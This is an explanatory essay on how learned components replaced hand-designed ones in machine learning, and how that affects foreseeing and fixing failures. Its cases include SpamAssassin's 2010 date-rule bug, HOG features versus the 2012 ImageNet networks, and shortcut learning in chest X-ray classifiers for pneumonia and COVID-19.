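# Replacing hand-designed machine learning components with learned ones: past cases and their effect on foreseeing and fixing failures

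## Hand-designed and learned components, and four measures of failure handling

In machine learning, part of a program's behaviour comes from data, and programmers write the rest. Spam filters, image classifiers, search engines, recommendation feeds and chatbots all depend on it. People still make many of the design decisions, such as which data to use, what the program should measure, how to lay out a network and which score to optimize. Over about fifteen years, developers have passed more and more of these decisions to training or automated search, often with better results. Accuracy figures do not measure whether the change also left developers less able to foresee failures or repair them.

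In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes a repeated pattern in this history. Researchers first try to program an intelligent system. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and have an algorithm learn how best to combine them. Eventually, with enough data and computing power, they have the algorithm learn the entire system, which often performs better and adapts more easily to new tasks. Clune was arguing for more automation, and he expected machine learning methods themselves to follow the pattern. His examples concern performance and barely cover maintenance.

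### The parts of a small system

For example, developers building a filter that sorts a company's incoming mail into spam and legitimate messages begin with data selection. They might take 50,000 past messages that staff have already labeled, and must decide whether to keep very old mail, mail in other languages, or forty copies of the same advertisement.

Features come next. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, defines a feature as a property of an instance that a system uses in a prediction task. The mail filter's features might include the number of links in a message or whether the message is dated in the future.

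The architecture is the form of the calculation that turns features into a verdict. The simplest form is a weighted sum. If x₁ to xₙ are the features and w₁ to wₙ their weights, the filter computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and treats the message as spam when the score reaches a threshold. A neural network chains many such sums, with a simple non-linear step after each. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares the weights, or parameters, to knobs. The architecture determines which programs the knobs can produce, and one setting of all the knobs is a model.

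Training settings control how the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, including the size of each step, the number of passes through the data, and the rule for each adjustment. The objective is the number that training is meant to improve. For the spam filter, it could be the number of misfiled messages, with a lost legitimate message perhaps counting ten times as much as spam that gets through.

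An image classifier has the same parts, with photographs instead of messages as inputs and, in older systems, measurements of edges and textures as features. *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024), a philosophical paper, distinguishes the training engine, which does the learning, from the model it produces. This distinction helps in diagnosing failures, because a wrong output may originate in the engine, the model or the data.

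### From hand-designed to learned

A component is hand-designed if a person specified its behaviour directly, as a rule, a formula or a chosen layout. It is learned if training fitted its behaviour to data. It is searched if an automated procedure picked it from options that people had defined, as when a program tries 200 network layouts and keeps the most accurate. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, tabulates the shift from hand-designed to learned components. In rule-based systems, people design everything between input and output. In traditional machine learning, people design the features, and training fits the mapping from features to output. In deep learning, training also produces the features, in several layers.

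Real components often fall between these definitions. In SpamAssassin, a free spam filter from the Apache Software Foundation, volunteers write rules by hand, each of which tests a message for some suspicious property. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the scores of the matching rules and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5.0. This is the weighted sum above, with every feature equal to 0 or 1.

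A program sets the weights, though. Up to version 3.0.0, the Apache SpamAssassin project used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies the better ones and discards the rest. It then switched to a perceptron, a neural network with a single unit. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, reported that the perceptron took about 15 seconds of processor time, while the genetic algorithm took several hours on high-end machines. The aim is to keep both false alarms and misses low, and the same method sets the weights of the filter's learned rules (Apache SpamAssassin, *How are the scores assigned?*).

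One SpamAssassin rule therefore combines a pattern that a volunteer wrote with a weight that an optimiser set. The weight was something like a searched component when the genetic algorithm set it, and a learned one when the perceptron did the same job. Google's engineers also fit some of the numbers inside search signals that they design by hand. Zinkevich recommends that developers who replace an old set of rules with a learned model feed the old rules in as features, because the rules hold intuition worth keeping. Even when a network learns its own features, people usually choose its layout, training set and objective. The labels "hand-designed", "searched" and "learned" therefore work best for particular pieces of behaviour, and after a failure it is useful to ask which piece caused it.

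### Anticipating and fixing a failure

A failure here is a recurring pattern of wrong behaviour that matters to users, such as a mail filter losing all mail from one supplier. A single misfiled message does not count, because every classifier makes some mistakes. Anticipating a failure means describing the pattern specifically enough to test for it before users meet it; a general warning that the filter will sometimes be wrong is not enough. Fixing a failure means changing the system so that the pattern stops and does not return.

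Four measures follow from these definitions. The table applies them to an invented case in which a trained mail filter starts sending genuine invoices to the junk folder.

| Measure | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Whether anyone described the failure in testable terms beforehand | No. The team had tested personal mail and newsletters, never invoices |
| Time to detect | The interval between the first harm and the developers' discovery of it | 19 days, until a supplier telephoned about an unpaid bill |
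| Repair cost | Labour, data, computing and the effort of delivering the repair | Two engineers for three days, 600 newly labelled invoices and one training run |
| Durability | Whether the repair held, and whether it broke anything else | Partly. Genuine invoices arrived again, but so did fake ones that the old model had caught |

The last row describes a common hazard with learned components. Training sets the weights jointly, so adding examples to correct how a model treats invoices can also shift the weights on features that had been catching fraud. Editing a hand-written rule changes only that rule, at least in principle.

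SpamAssassin is a real example of a hand-designed component, with mixed results on the four measures. Its rule FH_DATE_PAST_20XX matched any message dated 2010 or later, on the assumption that such a date was "grossly in the future". Uhlar (2008), in *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, complained to the developers that another rule already covered future dates, so a single wrong date could add up to 7.283 points to a message's spam score. In November 2008 Lee Maguire added to the same report that the rule would start to match legitimate mail in 14 months. In June 2009 a developer changed the pattern to match only 2020 and later, but nobody sent the change out to installed copies.

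On 1 January 2010 the rule began to add about 3.4 points to every correctly dated message. With a threshold of 5.0, any message that had at least 1.6 points for other reasons now counted as spam. Users noticed at once, as the reports in Apache SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010) show. The project released a corrected rule at around 19:00 UTC the same day, and O'Shea announced it and apologised in *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (2010).

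The repair changed one character, but delivering it took much more work. The tracker entry Lysis opened for the Ubuntu operating system, *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, lists separate fixes for five Ubuntu releases. One administrator installed the update but still saw the penalty on all his mail, and eventually found that he had been restarting the wrong program. The patch only moved the date to 2020, so the fault remained, and one commenter predicted that it would "bite again in 10 years". The developers later removed the rule from their main development version (Apache SpamAssassin, *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules*, 2010).

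The hand-written rule did very well on foresight, because Maguire, an outsider, could read one line and predict the failure to the month. Had a trained filter picked up the same habit from the mail of 2007, he would have had no such line to read. But his prediction didn't help, because the project never released the change that followed from it. The error was serious because of the rule's weight, which the optimiser had set using only mail from before 2010. On such mail, a rule against dates in the 2010s would have looked nearly flawless.

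Zinkevich considers a simple heuristic a good way to launch a product, but he holds that a complex one is unmaintainable and that a learned model is easier to update. He also warns that silent failures are more common in machine learning than in other systems. If a data table stops updating, the model adjusts and its quality decays slowly, with no error message. Google Play once relied on a table that had been stale for six months, and refreshing it was enough to raise the install rate by 2%. Time to detect was poor compared with SpamAssassin's New Year's Day failure, although the fault lay in the data supply and would have affected any program that read the table. Zinkevich bases his claims about maintenance and silent failures on experience at one company and gives no counts for either.

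### Why the cases are hard to compare

Developers mostly turned to machine learning for tasks where hand-written rules had already failed. *Dive into Deep Learning* contrasts an online shop, whose logic a team can work out at a whiteboard, with a phone that must recognise a spoken wake word. The phone's microphone produces roughly 44,000 samples a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably maps them to yes or no. The textbook advises readers not to use machine learning if they can write a program that works every time. A trained wake-word detector therefore has no hand-written equivalent of similar quality, and its failures occur on a task that rules never performed. Learned systems have also tended to serve more people, which increases the harm from any one fault and the chance that somebody reports it. For both reasons, a simple count of failures would be unfair to learned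 systems.

Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. Suppose an old filter misfiles 50 of every 1,000 messages and its learned successor misfiles 10. Developers can trace and fix 40 of the old filter's errors but only 2 of the new one's. The repair rate falls from 80% to 20%, yet users see 8 errors instead of 10. The new filter is the better one to install, even though developers have less control over its failures. Much of the argument about learned components comes from people confusing the question of which component to install with the question of whether developers have lost control over failures.

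The public record of failures is also uneven. SpamAssassin's mistake is easy to reconstruct because the project's bug tracker is public, but few companies publish anything comparable about their own filters. The stale table at Play is publicly known only because an insider mentioned it, without giving a date. Silent failures must be the worst recorded, since some are never noticed. This probably makes learned components look more reliable than they are, if Zinkevich is right that they fail silently more often. Research attention may have the opposite effect, because academics write papers about the faults of learned systems, which are the current technology, while the faults of a rule set are forgotten once it is discarded.

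The evidence does not include a long parallel run, in which the old and new systems receive the same inputs for a year or two while separate teams maintain them and log each failure. Developers do compare systems at launch. Zinkevich describes side-by-side analysis of an old system and its machine-learned replacement, but as a way for a team to discover that it wants a different objective. After launch, a company has little reason to pay to maintain the system it rejected. A before-and-after history can therefore show that a failure took six months to notice, but not that the hand-designed predecessor would have done better over the same period.

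### Opaque weights and opaque design processes

Critics often call learned systems black boxes, a phrase that covers two conditions that affect developers differently. The first is opaque weights, meaning that a trained network's numbers work but reading them does not show why. Such a network may rely on a shortcut, a cue unrelated to its intended task, that ordinary tests do not reveal. The second is an opaque design process, in which no person made or can explain the design choices.

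*Search versus design* explains why it is hard to trust learned weights. It defines "search" broadly, as any process that evaluates many candidates against an objective, which includes ordinary training. Its example is a program that must sort lists of whole numbers without error. An engineer could train a neural network on unlimited examples and see it pass every test, but the tests would still have a longest list and a largest number, and the engineer could not be sure from the millions of parameters that the network works beyond them. A sorting program written by a person comes in parts, each with a short, accurate explanation that a reviewer can check. The essay acknowledges that the example favours design, since sorting has a known direct solution and machine learning is meant for problems that have none.

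Developers who cannot read a system's weights can still examine how it was built. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose, made choices and assumptions, and judged it fit for use, and others can examine all of that. One of his examples is a credit model that learns to rate borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which may well correlate with income. A reviewer can reject this model knowing only which inputs it uses and what the lender wants it for, since good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

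Kroll's argument depends on a person having made the choices and being able to answer for them. He acknowledges that some builders apply learning to data without considering what it should capture, and he calls that malpractice, a failure of duty by an identifiable person. If an automated process chose the data, layout and objective and left no record of why, his fallback would be much weaker. A team could still test the system's inputs and outputs, but it would have to run experiments to learn why the process had excluded a source of data. Failures would then be harder to foresee and fix, even if the weights were no less readable than before.

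Clune was less sure that this problem matters. He accepted that building an AI system piece by piece is likely safer, because the builders would understand relatively more about what each module learns and why. But he added that current networks are already very hard to understand, and that larger ones may be so hard to understand that adding to the difficulty makes no difference. This is plausible for weights but less convincing for the design process, because developers who cannot read the weights at all can still review and reverse their own decisions.

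Most of the replacements of the past fifteen years tested only the first condition. When developers adopted learned image features, trained rankers, reward models and learned data filters, they still chose the training data, the objective and usually the layout. Architecture search and searched update rules come closer to an opaque process, because a program made a choice that a person used to make. But people still wrote the list of options and the score used to choose among them, and they could read the winning layout or formula afterwards.

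## How learned image features replaced engineered ones

Around 2012, most computer vision researchers believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the field's leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because its neural network gave no insight into how to design one, not because of its accuracy. Engineered features were supposed to provide that insight. While neural networks were replacing these features, two research groups examined how much insight they gave.

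### From pixels to a label before 2012

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values. A shadow or a small movement changes nearly all of them, even when the object stays the same. Engineered features were formulas for measurements that change less.

The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, was one of the most widely used engineered image features. Dalal and Triggs proposed it for finding people in images in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, and the brightness above from the brightness below. The two differences give the strength and direction of the local edge. The program then divides the image into small square cells and adds up the edge strengths in each cell by direction, typically using cells of 8 by 8 pixels and nine direction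 bins of 20 degrees. It then rescales the totals by the overall edge strength in the neighbourhood.

A patch of 4 by 4 pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the top row is 10, 10, 10, 10 and each of the three rows below it is 10, 10, 40, 50. The patch could be the corner of a brighter object on a dark background. The four middle pixels form the cell.

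| Pixel in the cell | Right minus left | Below minus above | Edge strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 30 | 0° |
| Upper right | 50 − 10 = 40 | 40 − 10 = 30 | √(40² + 30²) = 50 | 37° |
| Lower left | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 30 | 0° |
| Lower right | 50 − 10 = 40 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 40 | 0° |

The bin for 0 to 20 degrees receives 30 + 30 + 40 = 100, the bin for 20 to 40 degrees receives 50, and the other seven stay at 0. Dividing by √(100² + 50²), about 112, gives 0.89 and 0.45. If the whole patch is dimmed to a tenth of its brightness, the bins receive 10 and 5, and rescaling gives 0.89 and 0.45 again. Real versions add a small constant before dividing, so the match is not quite exact. A person would see an almost uniform black square, but the classifier receives nearly the same numbers. This helps detect a pedestrian at dusk, but it also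 gives faint background clutter the same weight as a well-lit object.

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform of David Lowe, applies a similar histogram to a single small patch and usually produces 128 numbers. To classify a whole photograph, developers computed SIFT descriptors for a great many patches and then had to condense them into one list of fixed length. The Fisher vector did this. Developers first fitted a mixture of Gaussians, a statistical model that describes the descriptors of many images as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. For each cluster, and for each number in the descriptor, the program then computed how far the patches of the new photograph deviated from the cluster's mean:

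G = (1 / (N√w)) × Σ γₙ(xₙ − μ)/σ

Here N is the number of patches, w the cluster's share of the mixture, γₙ the degree to which patch n belongs to the cluster, xₙ the patch's value, and μ and σ the cluster's mean and standard deviation. If μ is 5, σ is 2 and three patches that belong wholly to the cluster have values 6, 7 and 8, the terms of the sum are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so these patches lie on average one standard deviation above the mean. A similar entry records how the patches' spread differs from the cluster's. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which used a database of labelled photographs, the University of Oxford's team used 1,024 clusters and obtained vectors of about 135,000 numbers.

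The final step was a linear classifier, which used the same kind of weighted sum as the mail filter, with a separate set of weights for each category. Training determined both these weights and the clusters. People had designed only the initial measurement, but every later step depended on it.

### Filters fitted to labels

A convolutional network starts from the pixels themselves. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. The program lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds the products and moves on to the next patch. HOG's left-right difference is also a filter, but a person chose its weights, −1, 0 and 1. The first layer of the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues built has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each has 363 weights. Nobody chose these weights, which began as random numbers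 close to zero.

During training, the program takes 128 labelled photographs at a time and computes a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The error is lower when the correct label gets a higher probability. The backpropagation algorithm works back through the layers to compute how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If the error would rise by 0.5 for each unit added to a weight, and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The actual rule also carries over part of the previous step and shrinks the weights slightly. Krizhevsky and colleagues made about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, or more than 800,000 updates, over five or six days.

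Many of the resulting filters responded to edges at particular angles, much as HOG does, and others to blobs of colour. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics processor, so the team split it across two that exchanged data only at certain layers. In every run, the filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour and those on the other largely specific to it, a division the team had not planned. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can display them as small pictures. Deeper layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and their weights are much harder to interpret.

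### The 2012 result

Entrants in the ImageNet contest could give five guesses for each photograph, because each photograph had only one label even if it showed several objects. The error rate is the share of test photographs whose label was not among the five guesses.

| Entry in 2012 | Features | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training photographs | Learned | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the supplied photographs only | Learned | 16.4% |
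| Tokyo | SIFT and three other engineered features, in Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| Oxford | SIFT and colour statistics, in Fisher vectors | 27.0% |

Accounts of the contest usually compare Toronto's 15.3% error with Tokyo's 26.2%. Toronto's 16.4% result is a fairer comparison, since the lower figure relied partly on two networks first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. The Toronto team got both results by averaging the predictions of several networks, and a single network had an error of about 18%. Even so, the gap was much larger than the gains from refining the engineered pipeline. Oxford's extra detectors and classifiers had lowered its error from 27.3% to 27.0%, and Tokyo's four variants were within 0.8 points of each other. The ImageNet organisers found that the network beat Tokyo's entry on nearly all categories, so the gain did not come from a few easy ones.

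Competitors switched quickly. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and in 2014 Google's entry reached an error rate of 6.7%. Detection, in which a program must also mark where each object is, changed more slowly. The 2013 detection winner, from the University of Amsterdam, still relied on engineered colour descriptors and used a network only to rescore the results.

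### How developers diagnosed the older detectors

Developers of engineered-feature detectors knew every formula the detectors used, but that knowledge did not explain why a detector failed. In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) examined two leading systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One system matched HOG templates of a whole object and its parts, and the other also used texture. The researchers sorted the most confident false alarms into four groups: a badly placed box around the right object, confusion with a similar object, confusion with a dissimilar object, and confusion with the background.

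For the HOG template detector, 51% of the false alarms for animals were confusions with similar categories, and 56% of those for people were badly placed boxes. The bottle detector often mistook people for bottles, which have similar outlines. Hoiem and colleagues also estimated how much each repair would raise average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Making partly hidden objects as easy to detect as fully visible ones would have added 0.05 or less. They worried that researchers would abandon a repair that worked because the overall score would barely change.

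The detectors' misses were harder to explain. Both systems failed to find 30 to 40% of objects even when the researchers accepted very uncertain detections. Small size was the best single explanation, but it accounted for only 20% of the entropy (uncertainty) in whether a detector found an object. Surprisingly, partly hidden objects were no more likely to be missed outright. The researchers could list unusual poses, viewpoints and appearances for the remaining misses, but these describe the failures more than they explain them.

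This kind of analysis needs only the photographs and the detector's outputs, so it works on a neural network as well as on HOG. It inspired a broader assessment of object detection by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2013), *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*. Northeastern University's *Diagnosing Human-Object Interaction Detectors* describes a later toolbox that measures how much accuracy would rise if each type of error disappeared. Hoiem and colleagues' diagnostic software had a fault, although its code was public. In November 2014, two years after the paper, they posted a note that some of the summary plots had been wrong and thanked an outside researcher, Shaoqing Ren, for noticing.

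In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues examined the features themselves. They started with a detector that had marked a patch of sea water as a car. They wrote that researchers often could not explain such errors and variously blamed the features, the training set or the learning algorithm. The team had released a first version of the work, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, in 2012, seven years after Dalal and Triggs published HOG, and believed they were the first to turn HOG descriptors back into images.

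The method uses two matched dictionaries, one of small image pieces (U) and one of the HOG values that correspond to them (V). Given a HOG descriptor φ, the program looks for a short recipe α, a list of how much of each piece to use, by minimising

‖Vα − φ‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term makes the recipe reproduce the descriptor, and the second keeps the recipe short. Applying the same recipe to the image pieces, Uα, gives a picture. The picture for the sea water looked like a car. Chair detectors had marked buses, and person detectors had marked cherries, and each reconstruction resembled the object that the detector had reported. The reconstruction of a photograph of a man in a dark room showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him. HOG's rescaling had amplified their faint edges, as in the dimmed patch above.

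Vondrick and colleagues then tested whether people could interpret the features. They showed online workers HOG data for 2,000 objects and asked which of 20 categories each object belonged to. With the standard HOG diagram, workers were right 19% of the time, against 5% for guessing. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT, who knew the HOG formula, were right only 23% of the time. With the new pictures, workers reached 38%.

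In another experiment, groups of 25 people judged whether each reconstruction showed a given object. People tied with the detector on cars and beat it slightly on chairs and more clearly on cats. They would have made few mistakes with the original photographs, and were nearly perfect on chairs, the one category tested that way. These results support the team's conclusion, at least for cars, that HOG discards information that no learning algorithm or larger dataset can restore. The results for cats suggest that the learning algorithm was partly at fault.

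The pictures are less direct evidence than they look, because the dictionaries come from natural images. A colour version often painted grass and sky correctly although HOG does not explicitly record colour, so some of what a viewer sees is inferred from the dictionary. The team reconstructed only the highest-scoring false alarms in a few categories, leaving many other errors unexamined. They explained the failures after the fact and proposed building better features, which meant abandoning HOG. They also applied the method to the Toronto network's features and recovered blurry shapes and colours, but for budget reasons they analysed detection failures only for HOG. There is no matching study of learned features for comparison.

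### What a developer could still change

The switch to learned features removed one place where developers could intervene and left the others.

| Part | Engineered pipeline | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A formula: difference filter, direction bins, cell size, rescaling | No formula, because training sets the filters |
| Layout | Templates, number of clusters, choice of features to combine | Number, size and connections of the layers |
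| Data | Training photographs | Training photographs and altered copies of them |
| Loss | The classifier's penalty for errors | One penalty that shapes every layer |
| Decision | A score threshold for each category | A score threshold for each category |

Access to the formula let Dalal and Triggs vary each stage of HOG and measure the effect, and they found that fine direction bins and good local rescaling both mattered. But the formula was a poor tool for repairing one failure. A developer who removed the rescaling to suppress the clutter in the dark room would also have made every pedestrian in shadow ten times fainter, as in the dimmed patch, and would have had to retrain the classifiers for all categories. Lee Maguire could predict the SpamAssassin failure from one line because the rule tested a single date, but the effect of a line in HOG depended on thousands of other values and on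 the learned weights applied to them.

Engineered and learned features handle changes in lighting differently. HOG's arithmetic ensures that dimming a patch of any image barely changes the output. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead randomly altered the colours and intensities of the training photographs so that the network would learn that lighting does not change what an object is. This lowered the error on first guesses by over 1%. This training encourages the network to ignore the kinds of variation it was trained on, but does not guarantee that it will ignore others. Developers can still specify the property they want, but they have to test whether the network acquired it.

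Hoiem and colleagues measured how one set of changes affected an older system, the HOG template detector. Between two releases, its developers had added templates and parts and let the program choose between left-facing and right-facing versions. Average precision, adjusted for how common each category is, rose from 0.24 to 0.28 over seven categories, and the detector coped better with unusual shapes and viewpoints. These were changes to the system's layout, which developers could still make after the switch to learned features. Clarifai, the company that won the 2013 ImageNet classification contest, chose its network layouts by hand with the help of a technique for visualising learned features, and reached an error of 11.7%. Automated search took over some of that work years later. For a network that relies on the wrong cue, such as the background, the most direct repair is to collect photographs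 in which the cue and the label no longer go together, and retrain.

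## Shortcuts in image classifiers, before and after learned features

Retraining on new photographs can fix a network that relies on the wrong cue, but only after somebody has noticed the cue. Accuracy figures seldom reveal it, because the training and test photographs usually come from the same collection, and a cue that appears with the right label in one set also appears with it in the other.

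### Rules that pass the test for the wrong reason

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat many apparently unrelated failures as instances of one problem. Their toy example uses images that each contain a star or a moon. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these images classified new ones correctly when the shapes were in their usual corners. When the corners no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' location instead of their shape.

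The team sorts decision rules into four nested groups. The largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever an image has a white pixel, since moons have white pixels too. The second contains the rules that get the training images right, and the third contains those that also get new images of the same kind right. The smallest group, which includes the intended rule, contains the few that keep working when the images change in ways that should not matter. A shortcut is a rule in the third group that fails when the images change in these ways.

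A classifier can pass the ordinary test on stars and moons in at least three ways. It can judge by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Scores on that test don't show which rule it uses. A test set with shapes of random sizes would expose pixel counting, but it would not expose the location rule unless the researchers also moved the shapes. Each special test set therefore checks for a cue that somebody has already thought of.

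Ordinary training favours any feature that separates the categories, whether or not the feature belongs to the object, so a classifier can learn a shortcut when the training data contain one. Cows mostly stand on grass, for example, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets still contain shortcut opportunities, many of which come from natural relationships like the one between cows and grass.

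Designers can prevent some shortcuts through their choice of network architecture. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, and according to Geirhos and colleagues this would have prevented it from learning the location rule. They also describe similar behaviour in animals. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint.

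### Pneumonia and the hospital

In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues presented CheXNet, a network they claimed could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays as well as radiologists do. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test of such networks on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

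The researchers used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. The share with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

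A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The pooled AUC was higher because the network could also raise it by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had a pooled AUC of 0.861.

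The overall pneumonia rates explain that figure. In the pooled test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If one X-ray of each kind is drawn at random, the rule ranks the pair correctly about 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half, so the total is 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86.

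Zech and colleagues then built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the share of pneumonia cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from the same sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
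| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on test X-rays from the hospitals used in training, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. This imprecision also weakens the reassuring result that networks trained on a single source did not perform significantly worse in Indiana.

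The team also trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays. One cue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. This near-perfect accuracy was the separate network's, although Geirhos and colleagues later attributed it to the pneumonia model. The evidence about the pneumonia networks is indirect, though the five groups make it strong.

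The journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reports that another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient ones without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one manufacturer's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so even a network trained and used at one hospital could still learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

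The study was a simulation, so the researchers found the main problem before these networks could affect a patient. They had stated the suspected failure in testable terms, which counts as foresight. But the test required X-rays from other hospitals, which most developers of such networks lacked or did not use.

### Repeating the mistake with COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, researchers published a series of networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. About half a year later, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that the usual way of assembling training data made shortcuts almost unavoidable. Developers had taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

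DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks the same way instead of testing the published ones. Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Performance again dropped sharply when they tested these networks on the first set of X-rays.

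They tested several other explanations. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed features, generalised no better. Generalisation also did not improve when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease on it.

To find out which cues the classifiers used, the researchers computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the image edges and the diaphragm. The team also trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added and removed markers. Each took about a week to train, compared with about five hours for a classifier.

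They then tested the cues directly. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect in only 4 of 1,000 trials. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. These results come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond to such cues but not how often the cues decided a diagnosis.

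Testing at an outside hospital, the remedy that follows from the pneumonia study, does not catch every shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both collections, so a network that relied on positioning would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

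According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of radiological models fit for clinical use, and shortcut learning was one major reason. The failure came more from how the data were collected than from opaque weights. Anyone who knew that positive and negative cases came from different sources could have predicted it without inspecting the models.

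### Elephant skin on a cat

Texture is a less clear-cut case of a shortcut, because an animal's skin is evidence of what the animal is. Convolutional networks did well on images that kept an object's texture but scrambled its shape, and badly on sketches. These results did not fit the common view among researchers that the networks recognised objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

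Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had ten people and four networks classify images in which shape and texture came from different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images, in 16 categories, by using a style-transfer program to repaint photographs of objects with the textures of others. The people saw each image for 300 milliseconds and were not told whether to judge by shape or texture.

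The team counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these. The networks chose it in 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet, the Toronto network of 2012). Many of the artificial images were hard for both people and networks, so the percentages measure preference between the two cues, not recognition accuracy.

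The standard test had not required networks to recognize an object's shape. Geirhos and colleagues also examined networks restricted to small patches of the image, which could not use an object's overall outline. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right label among its five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When the team replaced the photographs' textures with the styles of random paintings, a network of the same design got only 10.0%.

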